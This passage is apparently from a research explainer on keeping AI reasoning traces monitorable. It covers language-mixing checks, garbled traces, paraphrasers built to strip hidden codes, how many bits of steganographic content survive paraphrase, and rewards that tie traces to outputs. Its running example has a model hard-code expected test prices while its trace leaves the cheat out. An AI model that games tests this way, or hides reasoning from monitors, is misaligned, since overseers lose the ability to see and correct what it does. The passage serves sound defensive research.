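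Mixing languages can therefore help or hurt. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's activations to predict which effect a given switch would have. During generation, they blocked switches predicted to hurt and forced ones predicted to help. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the Chinese examination problems, though the gains varied considerably between test splits. The method was not designed for readability, and on the examination problems about two-thirds of its interventions pushed the model toward English. A developer who wanted readable traces could try blocking harmful switches without forcing any.

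The 5.6-point loss may overstate how much performance a model would lose if it were trained to use one language. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint can reduce performance, and QwQ-32B-Preview had never been trained under one. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model was trained with a language reward, and its math accuracy barely changed. The two experiments used different models and different math problems, so they don't show how much of the 5.6 points training would recover.

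Telling a model in the prompt which language to think in often does not work. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models this instruction and tested them on math and science questions in 11 languages. Distilled-R1-32B, the largest distilled model, complied on only 46.3% of the AIME problems. When told to think in French, it almost always thought in English.

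The researchers then began each trace for the model with a sentence in the requested language, saying that the model would think in that language as requested. This made nearly all the traces match the requested language but usually lowered accuracy. The table shows results with and without this sentence, averaged over the 11 languages. MGSM is a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Model | Questions | Traces in requested language | Accuracy |
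|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1-7B | AIME | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% |
| Distilled-R1-32B | AIME | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Distilled-R1-32B | GPQA | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| Distilled-R1-32B | MGSM | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | AIME | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | GPQA | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | MGSM | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

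Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less accuracy. On AIME, this is true only of the loss as a share of original accuracy, which was about a third for the two 32-billion-parameter models and between 44% and 52% for the smaller ones. In percentage points, Skywork-OR1-32B lost more than any other model. On easy problems, the large models lost little or nothing.

Much of this loss of accuracy comes from the choice of language. The models were more accurate when they reasoned in English, even if the question was in another language. A developer whose monitors read English could require English traces and probably lose much less accuracy than these averages suggest. Users who don't read English would then need a translation to check the reasoning. Qi and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on as few as 100 examples of reasoning in Japanese, Thai or Telugu.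 Afterwards, it used the requested language more often but still lost accuracy.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may lose less, especially if their developers trained them to reason in more languages.

### Whether unreadable text does useful work

Someone who knows both Chinese and English can read a trace that mixes them, but some traces contain strings of unrelated words that nobody can follow. Jose (2025) examined such text in several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and models from the Qwen family, in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. A check that removes these strings will reduce accuracy if they help a model reach its answer, but not if they are noise.

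For the R1 test, Jose took 100 difficult science questions from GPQA, removed the answer choices and generated three traces per question. GPT-4o scored each trace, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average was 4.30, and 29.4% of the traces scored above 7.

A later rerun casts doubt on these figures. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, repeated the test with Jose's code but got R1's responses from the hosting company Novita instead of Targon. Because R1's weights are public, many companies run the model on their own servers, where a faulty setup can produce gibberish.

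| Measure | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| Incorrect answers on the questions with the least legible Targon traces | 78% | 48% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. Both companies appear to have used the same reduced numerical precision, so precision alone does not explain the difference. The last row may exaggerate the gap, because nostalgebraist picked those questions because Targon's traces had scored badly on them, and any second attempt would likely have improved somewhat. But Novita's version was also more accurate overall, so the gibberish was unlikely to be a sophisticated way of reasoning that readable text could not match.

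In a reply to the note, Jose was convinced that faulty setups had contaminated the results and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose had also heard from others that the judge gave some hard-to-follow but readable traces illegibility scores that were too high. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and describes the limits of using language models to judge it. A judge might, for example, penalize Chinese words that make sense in context.

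Jose also tested whether more readable traces were less often correct, by generating 100 traces for each of 100 questions. On many individual questions, the more legible traces did better or worse, but overall, legibility and correctness were barely correlated. Jose finds other experiments in the paper interesting because they suggest that models get some use out of illegible text. Jose also thinks the Qwen results depend less on the hosting company, but is not confident.

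Garbled text in a trace can help a model answer correctly even when readable text would help more. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly with partly garbled traces. If researchers stop each trace where it becomes garbled and ask for an answer, accuracy falls to 50%. If they instead resample until the whole trace is readable, accuracy rises to 65%. A developer could then require readable traces without losing accuracy, but not by simply deleting the garbled parts.

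The rerun bears on the second comparison, but only indirectly, because it changed both the server and the text. In the discussion below the note, nostalgebraist also suspected that Targon's gibberish added nothing, but had not tested this. QwQ-32B-Preview's mix of Chinese and English is better evidence that hard-to-read text can be useful. Forcing the model to use Chinese reduced accuracy on one set of problems and raised it on another.

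A developer who finds gibberish in a model's traces should therefore check the server and sampling settings before adding a penalty to training. Jose noted that a lower temperature, which makes the model choose likely tokens more often, also reduced illegible text. If the server is at fault, a language reward would put unnecessary training pressure on the trace.

### Passing the check with a step missing

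Odd word use can also pass a language check. According to nostalgebraist, traces from OpenAI's o3 on the same science questions start out strange but legible and soon become much harder to follow, with phrases like "vantage parted illusions". Every word in that phrase is English, so DeepSeek's formula would give it a full score. Scoring each trace by its likelihood under the model from before reinforcement learning should flag such phrases. *DeepSeek-R1*'s training objective includes a term that works on a similar principle, keeping the model close to an earlier version of itself. A language check would not detect a private code in fluent English either.

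Nor can it detect missing reasoning. In the postage example, the fluent trace left out the decision to write in the three expected prices. Compare it with an invented trace that admits the cheat but uses one Chinese word, 所以, which means "so":

The tests cover only 1, 2 and 5 kg, 所以 I will hard-code 4, 6 and 12 euros.

| Check | Fluent trace, cheat omitted | Mixed trace, cheat admitted |
|---|---|---|
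| Share of words in English | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Filter that rejects any mixing | Keeps it | Rejects it |
| Constraint to English | Leaves it unchanged | Forces another word in place of 所以 |
| Reader can see the hard-coding | No | Yes |

The constraint does the least harm here, since the model would probably write "so" and then admit the cheat. The filter is the most harmful because it discards the trace that admits the cheat and keeps the misleading one for the model to imitate. Emmons and colleagues score coverage separately from legibility because of cases like this.

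## Requiring the reasoning to survive paraphrase

Rewording a trace may reveal a private code in ordinary English, which a language check can't detect. Another model, the paraphraser, rewords the trace without changing its meaning, and the original model answers from the new version. If the original model gets fewer answers right, the exact wording may have carried useful information that a person reading for the meaning would miss.

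Developers can use a paraphraser to test a finished model, to rewrite reasoning traces during reinforcement learning so that a private code earns no reward, or to produce reworded traces for a new model to imitate.

### The test step by step

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

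1. The model reasons in writing about a question.
2. A paraphraser rewords the beginning of the trace, up to a chosen sentence. It doesn't see the question, so it has no reason to steer the text toward the right answer.
3. The original model continues from the reworded text, finishes its reasoning and answers.
4. The researchers repeat this with more of the trace reworded and compare accuracy with that of the original traces.

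They reworded only the beginning because the last sentences usually state the answer, which the model could copy from a complete paraphrase.

Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model under pressure to be both correct and brief might pack information into its phrasing. They found no sign of this, since paraphrasing the reasoning hardly changed accuracy on almost all the question sets. But the reasoning averaged only four sentences, and on most sets it raised accuracy only slightly. The gain was large on algebra problems, from 28% to 43%, but only 0.77 points on easy science questions, so losing information in a paraphrase could hardly have lowered accuracy there.

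### What a drop in accuracy proves

Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 questions and get these results (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No trace | 40% |
| Original trace | 80% |
| Original trace, written in separate blocks but not reworded | 77% |
| Trace written in blocks, each one reworded | 72% |

The trace adds 40 points to this model's score, and the reworded version adds 8 fewer. Making the model write in blocks accounts for 3 of those 8 points, and the rewording accounts for the other 5, an eighth of the trace's benefit. With 1,000 questions, chance would rarely produce a 5-point gap.

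The 5 points still don't prove that the model uses a private code. The paraphraser may have miscopied a number or dropped a condition, the new style may have distracted the model, or the reasoning may have been too advanced for the paraphraser to follow. Researchers can narrow down the cause by repeating the test with a different paraphraser and having people check the rewrites that turned right answers into wrong ones. If most of those rewrites contain mistakes, the test has mainly measured the paraphraser's errors. A model may also notice that someone has altered its trace, a complication that *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) investigates.

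In exploratory work for Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, asking a model to break its thoughts into blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy on the MATH problems by 7%. Without the control in the third row, that loss would have looked like evidence of hidden content.

Little or no drop in accuracy after paraphrasing isn't conclusive either. If the paraphraser disrupts only a fifth of the patterns that the model relies on, a 2-point drop could mean that about 10 points of accuracy depend on them. The reasoning might also contain a coded motive that the model doesn't need to solve the problem, so removing it wouldn't change accuracy.

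Accuracy is a coarse measure too, because a model can become much less sure of an answer and still give it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead compares the log-probabilities a model assigns to an answer given the original trace and given an altered one. The researchers test this measure on models they trained to reason in code, so they know which traces should fail.

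### How much hidden information gets through

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much of a hidden message survives paraphrase. They built their own ways of hiding messages in text, which they expected to be stronger than anything a model of the time would learn, and then had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the results. If a message is *n* bits long and a share *f* of the messages arrives intact, they estimate the hidden information per answer as

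C = n − f·log₂(1/f) − (1 − f)·log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For example, if 5% of 30-bit messages arrive intact, C is about 1.2 bits. Paraphrasing almost always brought C below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. The lowest rates required both a paraphraser that was given the question and a separate penalty for answers that looked abnormal.

Three bits can distinguish eight possibilities, which is far too little for a chain of hidden calculations. But a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to cheat on a test, takes only one bit to record. Longer traces can also carry more. At four characters per token, a 20,000-token trace is about 80 kilobytes, so at three bits per kilobyte it could carry about 240 bits.

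The method depends on a paraphraser that is too weak to recognize and preserve the hidden content but strong enough to keep the visible content intact. Roger and Greenblatt warn that such a paraphraser may become harder to find if the best models become much more capable than the ones developers can trust to paraphrase. They also expect more trouble with code, where a weak paraphraser may fail to identify which details it can safely change.

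### How likely private codes are

Roger and Greenblatt showed that a private code can help a model. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which harmless-looking text encoded one intermediate step. The model had to work out a user's political views from indirect clues and give answers that matched them. Its answers matched 80% of the time with the hidden step and 54% with no intermediate reasoning. Even though the examples taught the code directly, two of the six training runs failed.

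A later paper, *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026), suggests that hidden reasoning is hard to learn. It compares three skills: hiding a given message in innocent text, reasoning in an openly illegible format, and reasoning inside text that looks like an innocent answer to something else. Models were far worse at the third, whether they learned from examples in the prompt, by imitation or through reinforcement learning.

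A length penalty probably makes open shorthand even more likely than a disguised code, because disguise takes extra words. This helps developers somewhat, since a legibility judge can detect shorthand without paraphrasing.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-235B could earn more reward by using its reasoning about one math question to help it answer another. The model never hid useful information in the text. Instead, it learned to raise its reward by making its reasoning about the first question longer. A length penalty would discourage this, so the result is less reassuring for a model under pressure to be brief. In a different setup, the model used some ordinary words as private signals, but they carried only surface-level information.

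### Training on paraphrased traces

In its main experiment, published in 2025, Anthropic used paraphrased training data instead of interrupting the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 correct math traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to imitate the paraphrases. It then compared this model with the same base model trained on the original traces. Because the new model learns the paraphraser's style, that style is less likely to distract it.

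The two versions had almost the same accuracy on MATH. Training on empty traces, or on traces that only counted from 1 to 3,000, gave poor results, so the model needed the reasoning. These results are good evidence that the early Claude model did not rely much on a private code for math. They are weaker evidence about other tasks, or about models trained under a strong length penalty. A code could also survive the rewording in a form that the new model learns.

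Accuracy was lower, especially for smaller models, when Anthropic paraphrased the traces in several pieces, which made their style less consistent. In another test, on one of the smaller models, randomly deleting 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% reduced it much more.

Paraphrasing can damage a trace in ways that accuracy scores don't show. In one of Anthropic's examples, the original model correctly calculates an answer of −2 and then sets out to double-check it. The paraphrase labels the calculation wrong, then repeats it with the same result. The paraphraser's instructions may be the cause. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) includes a prompt, derived from Anthropic's, that recommends a simple sentence such as "this is wrong" whenever the trace changes course.

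The model trained on the paraphrases seems to have learned the same habit. On the same problem, it writes down the correct sine and cosine and then calls them wrong. A few examples can't show how common this is, but a monitor could no longer treat a statement that a result is wrong as a sign that the model had found an error. Developers who train on paraphrases should check the rewrites for changes in how much doubt they express, as well as for wrong numbers.

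### A paraphraser inside the training loop

During reinforcement learning, a paraphraser with fixed weights can also rewrite each trace before the model answers or continues. If the model drifts into shorthand that the paraphraser can't rewrite accurately, information is lost, the answers get worse and the reward falls. Training therefore favors text that keeps its meaning when paraphrased.

This requirement could counteract a length penalty without an extra term in the reward. Under Arora and Zanette's penalty, the cryptic 400-token trace from the earlier example earned 0.92 and the clear 1,200-token trace earned 0.76. Suppose the paraphraser gets the cryptic trace wrong half the time, and the model then answers wrongly. The cryptic trace's average reward falls to 0.46, so training favors the clear one. But if the paraphraser always gets the shorthand right, training still favors the cryptic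 trace. The method therefore keeps reasoning legible to the paraphraser but not necessarily to people, who may be much worse at interpreting shorthand.

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a version with three separate models, which *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes as follows:

1. A "mind" reads the question and writes a trace.
2. A paraphraser with fixed weights writes several versions of that trace with the same meaning.
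3. A "mask" reads the question and one of the versions, and writes the answer.

Training updates both the mind and the mask according to the quality of the answer. Since they don't share weights, training the mask to make its answers look harmless does not directly change how the mind writes. The paraphraser makes it harder for the two to develop a shared code. A length penalty would still affect the mind, however, because it applies directly to the reasoning trace.

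The main danger is that the models learn a code that survives paraphrasing. The *Roadmap* cites an experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which two language models, trained explicitly against a paraphraser, still exchanged hidden information. The *Roadmap* suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only when the model is in use. If the model stays accurate once the paraphraser is added, that is some evidence that it isn't relying on a code. If training without a paraphraser produces a code, developers could train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one.

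In *Why Don't We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, which discusses Kokotajlo's idea under its original name, abramdemski argues that the defense is limited by the quality of the paraphraser. The paraphraser must know many ways to express the same content and resist manipulation by the text it reads. He would also penalize a model whose results depend heavily on the wording of its trace. Other researchers would penalize a model for changing what a given trace means.

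Abramdemski considers the three-model design a great experiment but doubts that it makes sense as a safety method for deployed models. The design works only if developers never train the mind's trace to look good. If they saw in the trace that the system was deceiving people, they could not use that observation in training to stop it. The mind would also learn whatever reasoning helps the mask succeed, including how to deceive. The disagreement is largely about whether detecting deception is worth this risk.

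The *Roadmap* also describes a design by Biddulph that needs no paraphraser. The model in training begins the trace, and a model with fixed weights takes over at a random point. Training reinforces only the last step before the handover, so the other model has to be able to follow that step. This might discourage shorthand, but the *Roadmap* warns that it could also limit compression and impair learning. As of October 2025, nobody had implemented the design, and few of the proposed training techniques had been tested empirically. Any estimate of how much a paraphraser in the loop would reduce accuracy is therefore still largely guesswork.

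### Terse text, exact notation and extra calls

Compressed traces are harder to paraphrase fairly than long ones. The cryptic postage trace, for example, is so short that a paraphraser cannot make it clear without adding words. A paraphraser that is allowed to add words may also supply reasoning the trace left out, which would help the model that answers. One that has to keep to the original length will leave most of the shorthand in place.

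Researchers have controlled the length of paraphrases in different ways. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* keeps each paraphrase to about the original word count. The prompt in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* forbids the paraphraser to shorten any step and allows very long output. Anthropic dropped about 10% of traces from its main experiment because their paraphrases were more than 25% longer or shorter than the original. If a model's reasoning is heavily compressed, the same filter might discard the most cryptic traces, which most need testing.

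A developer who puts a paraphraser in the training loop must also decide whether the length penalty applies to the model's own text or to the paraphrase. If it applies to the model's text, the model can reduce the penalty by using abbreviations that the paraphraser then expands. Abbreviations save little when the penalty applies to the paraphrase. For example, if the paraphraser turns both a cryptic 400-token trace and a plain 1,200-token trace into about 1,200 tokens of plain prose, the two receive about the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor the cryptic one. The model could still shorten the paraphrase by leaving out steps.

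Math and code pose another problem, because the exact notation is part of the meaning. If a paraphraser changes "at most 5" to "below 5", it alters the problem, and renaming a variable in one place can break a program. Accuracy could then drop even if the reasoning contained no private code. The paraphraser could copy formulas and program code unchanged, but that would leave the same loophole as a language check that skips them.

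*Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) rewrites an agent's past reasoning in styles that range from relaxed prose to telegraphic notes, each within a fixed word-count range. The rewriting model is instructed to keep every relevant number, uncertainty, correction, rejected option and intended next action. A developer could give a paraphraser similar instructions. Rewriting old reasoning could also save tokens in later steps without rewarding the model for thinking tersely.

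Every paraphrase requires another model call. Rewriting a 1,200-token trace in one go adds about 1,200 tokens of output. If the paraphraser instead rewrites the trace in ten blocks of 120 tokens and rereads the trace so far each time, it reads 6,600 tokens instead of 1,200. During training, with 16 attempts per prompt and four paraphrases of each attempt, Kokotajlo's design would need 64 rewrites per prompt.

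The published costs are a mixture of measurements and estimates:

| Cost | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH after training on paraphrases (Anthropic) | Almost no change | Measured |
| Accuracy on MATH when the model writes in blocks, without rewording (Anthropic) | 7% lower | Measured in an exploratory test |
| Quality of open-ended answers after paraphrase (Roger and Greenblatt) | 8% lower | Measured, with GPT-4 as judge |
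| Apparent quality of math reasoning after paraphrase (Roger and Greenblatt) | Very small loss | Measured, ignoring whether the final answer was right |
| Price of using a model with a paraphraser (Roger and Greenblatt) | 5% higher | Estimated from October 2023 prices |
| Waiting time with a paraphraser (Roger and Greenblatt) | 50% longer | Estimated from October 2023 speeds |

The 5% estimate assumed that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far cheaper model, would paraphrase GPT-4's reasoning. If only a model close to the original in size can follow its reasoning, paraphrasing will cost much more. Compression makes this worse, because it shortens the trace but may not shorten the paraphrase.

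### A missing step passes the test

A trace can survive paraphrase and still lack the step that a monitor needs. The fluent postage trace, for example, omits the decision to hard-code the prices. If a paraphraser reworded every sentence without changing the meaning, the model would probably still hard-code the prices and pass the tests, because that decision was never in the text.

A model can also pass the paraphrase test without using its trace. When Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, the model's final answer changed less than 10% of the time on three question sets, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. If the model would give the same answer without its trace, rewording the trace will make little difference. Researchers should therefore first measure how well the model does with no trace, and rely on the paraphrase test only where the trace clearly helps, since a longer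 or clearer trace doesn't necessarily help.

Some paraphrasers could even reduce coverage. Roger and Greenblatt told one of theirs to keep only information relevant to the question, so it could leave out a motive, as a translator could.

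## Rewarding traces that predict the output

Paraphrasing can't expose steps that a model leaves out of its trace. Developers could discourage such omissions by rewarding each trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues added this reward to reinforcement learning in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), first released in February. In October, Anwar and colleagues used it in *Monitorability Is Trainable* to repair a model after a length penalty had shortened its traces.

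### The score for one trace

Both papers try to increase the conditional mutual information between trace and output, written I(O; Z | X). It measures how much the trace Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for a reader who already knows the prompt X. GRPO makes it easy to estimate, because the model has already answered each prompt several times. For each output oᵢ, the developer calculates how probable the model would find it after its own trace zᵢ and after every other trace in the group. The reward is

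rᵢ = log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (average of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all traces zₖ in the group)

The average includes the output's own trace. With three attempts at a prompt, the reward might be:

| Probability after its own trace | Probability after the two other traces | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.5 | log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | log(0.9/0.9) = 0 |
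| 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.7 | log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 |

In the first row, the trace makes the output much more likely than the other traces do, so someone who reads it learns something about the output. In the second, the model would probably have given the same output after any of the traces. In the third, the output is more likely after the other traces than after its own.

Both papers also divide the reward by the length of the output, so that a model can't get a higher reward by writing longer outputs. Before that division, the reward can't exceed the logarithm of the group size, which is about 2.8 for 16 attempts.

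The postage task shows how this could encourage a model to admit cheating. Suppose two of four attempts hard-code the three prices, using the same program, and the other two repair the tariff code. In one cheating attempt, the model states its plan openly in the trace, and the hard-coded program has a probability of 0.9 given that trace. The other cheating attempt has the fluent trace that omits the decision, and the program's probability given that trace is 0.5. Given either honest trace, its probability is 0.05. The average across the four traces is 0.375, so the open trace gets a reward of 0.88 and the fluent one gets 0.29.

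If all four attempts hard-code the prices, and the program has a probability of 0.9 after every trace, the open trace gets no reward. The reward therefore favors disclosure when the model sometimes cheats, but not when it always cheats in the same way. Similarly, in the depreciation example, mentioning the motive, the manager's bonus, gets no reward if the model would answer €2,400 either way.

### Training without a monitor

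The calculation uses only the model's own probabilities. Developers don't need an answer key, examples of cheating or a monitor, so they can train on this reward before they know what a monitor will look for. They also avoid teaching the model the weaknesses of a particular monitor.

Anwar and colleagues suggest that MacDermott and colleagues may have had little success rewarding a monitor's correct predictions because a right-or-wrong signal gives the model little guidance on how to change its trace. Mutual information gives a graded score instead.

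The method requires more computation. For a group of 16 attempts, the model must calculate 256 probabilities, one for each pairing of an output with a trace. Each calculation takes less computation than writing a new attempt because the model only scores existing text.

The method also puts direct optimization pressure on the trace, which Anthropic said it had avoided for Claude Opus 4.5. Anwar and colleagues see their method as an addition to such practices. Their case depends on the claim that rewarding a trace for predicting the output is safer than rewarding it for looking good. That is plausible, but a trace can predict the output and still lack the information a monitor needs.

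### Information that doesn't help a monitor

Let Y be a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats, and let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the trace as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

A trace that contains no information about cheating therefore can't help a monitor detect it. But the reward measures information about the whole output, which has two parts:

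I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part is information about whether the program cheats, and the second is everything else the trace reveals about the program. Training can increase the total by increasing only the second part.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write any of four postage programs. Two cheat by hard-coding the prices, and two repair the tariff code. In each pair, the result variable is named "price" in one program and "cost" in the other. A trace that reveals only the variable name rules out two of the four programs, and so does a trace that reveals only whether the model will cheat. Both traces contain the same amount of information about the output, but only the second helps the monitor detect cheating.

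Long outputs could make this problem worse. If each token of a 200-token program is 2% more likely after its own trace than after the others, the whole program is more than 50 times as likely. In a group of 16, the reward would be about 2.5 out of a possible 2.8 before dividing by length. A trace that describes the coding style but omits the motive might get this reward.

Anwar and colleagues argue that the reward should generally help if training only adds information to a trace. In that case, no property of the output becomes harder for an ideal monitor to predict, and at least one becomes easier. They acknowledge that training may not work this way. A length penalty makes this assumption less plausible because it pushes the model to delete text. The model could replace an admission of cheating with a shorter description of the program's layout and still increase the total information in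 the trace.

A monitor must also be able to understand the trace. *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It* lists this as a separate requirement. If a model writes its traces in a code that only it can decode, the traces can predict its outputs perfectly and still be useless to people.

### Making a private code costly

The October version of the method limits how much training can change the meaning of a trace. It compares the probabilities of different outputs after a given trace with those of the model at the start of this training. The comparison uses the χ² divergence:

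χ² = sum over outputs of (new probability)² / (old probability) − 1

Suppose a postage trace ends with "Proceed as usual." At first, the model repairs the tariff code after this trace 90% of the time and hard-codes the prices the other 10%. Training could turn the sentence into a private signal for cheating, so that the model hard-codes the prices 90% of the time. The trace would then predict the output well, but a human reader would still expect a repair.

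The divergence for this change is 0.9²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.9 − 1, or about 7.1. Anwar and colleagues set budgets between 0.2 and 1 in their experiments, so the code would incur a large penalty. A smaller change, from 10% to 20%, adds only 0.11. The model can avoid the penalty altogether by writing a trace that already leads to hard-coding, such as a plain statement that it will write in the three prices.

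Anwar and colleagues limit how much the frequency of each output can change after a given trace. The model can still choose different traces and, through them, different outputs. Limiting only how often each output occurs overall would not prevent a private code, because the model could swap the meanings of two equally common traces. The trace that used to precede a repair would then precede a cheat, and vice versa, but the overall rate of cheating would stay the same.

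The method adjusts the strength of the limit automatically during training, much as LEASH adjusts its length penalty. If the divergence exceeds the budget, the limit gets more weight, and if it falls below the budget, the information reward gets more. The information reward directly trains only the tokens of the trace, while the limit trains only the tokens of the output.

This safeguard has two likely gaps. A conditional divergence is normally an average over traces, so a code that appeared in only 5% of them would add about 0.36 to the average and could fit within a budget of 0.5. The limit also preserves whatever the traces meant when repair began, so if a length penalty had already led the model to use a private shorthand, the limit would discourage changes to its meaning.

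The October version also caps the rewards within each group at the 75th percentile. This concentrates training on the least informative 75% of traces, because the model gains nothing by making its best traces even more informative. Anwar and colleagues compared the cap with a plain average, and the cap produced higher judged monitorability in every comparison. For the most heavily compressed model on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the score was 3.465 with the cap and 3.364 without it.

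### Repairing a compressed model

To test repair after compression, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to answer GPQA science questions more briefly. They penalized length only when all eight attempts at a question were correct. Responses up to the median length of the eight received no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rose steadily to 1 for the longest response, which canceled its reward for a correct answer.

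The researchers saved the model after 100 and 200 steps, then trained each version with the information reward and the χ² limit. They tested the models on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote four traces per question. GPT-5.6-Luna scored the traces for legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4, and the geometric mean of the two was the monitorability score.

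Two percentages summarize the results. If M is the monitorability score and L is the median trace length,

monitorability loss recovered = (M repaired − M compressed) / (M original − M compressed)

token savings kept = (L original − L repaired) / (L original − L compressed)

On GPQA-Diamond, monitorability fell from 3.794 to 3.480 after 200 steps and rose to 3.657 after repair with a budget of 1. Repair therefore recovered 0.177 of the 0.314 points lost. Median trace length fell from 881 tokens to 261, then rose to 384 after repair, so 497 tokens of the 620-token reduction remained. The table shows values for all three question sets before compression, after compression and after repair.

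| Measure | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged monitorability | 3.794 → 3.480 → 3.657 | 3.958 → 3.872 → 3.908 | 3.869 → 3.628 → 3.685 |
| Median trace length in tokens | 881 → 261 → 384 | 258 → 89 → 119 | 2,646 → 1,255 → 1,637 |
| Accuracy | 50.4% → 44.3% → 46.6% | 78.6% → 75.5% → 76.7% | 77.9% → 58.8% → 64.2% |
| Monitorability loss recovered | 56.3% | 42.4% | 23.6% |
| Token savings kept | 80.2% | 82.2% | 72.5% |

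The GPQA-Diamond questions come from the same collection as the training questions, so MMLU-Pro and AIME are better tests of whether the repair works on new material. The repair helped less on those two benchmarks, and least on AIME. The repaired traces were also 30% to 47% longer than the compressed ones, which is easy to miss because the repair kept a large share of the savings in length.

Accuracy rose slightly during repair, even though the reward did not depend on correct answers. The model had lost 19 percentage points on AIME during compression and regained only about five. Anwar and colleagues call the effect of compression on performance slight, but a developer would probably not deploy a model that had lost this much accuracy, however readable its traces were.

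The judge's scores also need some caution. The repaired model scores 3.465 on GPQA-Diamond in the comparison of the capped and average rewards, but what appears to be the same model scores 3.657 in the main results. That gap is larger than the improvement from repair, so differences within one set of scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

Some evidence of improvement doesn't depend on a readability judge. Anwar and colleagues applied the reward to a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model that they had not deliberately damaged. Two monitors read partial traces and predicted whether the rest of the response would be unsafe. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 11 points on three sets of harmful requests. In the repaired GPT-OSS-120B, 41.9% of traces had at least one step that measurably changed the chance of the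 final answer, up from 37.4%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Anwar and colleagues also checked whether repair made the model better at following instructions about how to write its trace, a skill it could use to hide its reasoning. After adjusting for trace length, the model followed such instructions 6.1% of the time after compression and 7.0% after repair, a change they do not consider meaningful. The original model did so 3.2% of the time, so compression may have had a larger effect than repair.

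### Repair or less compression

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens. A developer could also get longer traces by compressing the model less. The version saved after 100 steps is a useful comparison because its traces were almost as long as the repaired model's.

| Questions | Model | Median tokens | Average monitorability | Average for the worst of four traces | Accuracy |
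|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 100 steps of compression | 367 | 3.617 | 3.335 | 46.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 200 steps, then repair | 384 | 3.657 | 3.444 | 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 100 steps of compression | 115 | 3.910 | 3.814 | 76.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 200 steps, then repair | 119 | 3.908 | 3.813 | 76.7% |
| AIME | 100 steps of compression | 1,583 | 3.734 | 3.474 | 60.8% |
| AIME | 200 steps, then repair | 1,637 | 3.685 | 3.493 | 64.2% |

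On MMLU-Pro, the two models are nearly identical. The repaired model has better traces on GPQA-Diamond, particularly among the worst ones, but its AIME traces are worse on average. It solved more AIME problems, although with only 60 problems the difference could be due to chance. Heavy compression followed by repair did little better than stopping the compression halfway.

Anwar and colleagues plot monitorability against token savings and compare their repaired models with a straight line between the original and compressed models. Most repaired models are above the line, so they are more monitorable than a straight-line trade-off would predict for the same token savings. But the more mildly compressed model from step 100 is also above the line between the original and the 200-step model on all three question sets, so being above the line doesn't show that repair is better than milder compression.

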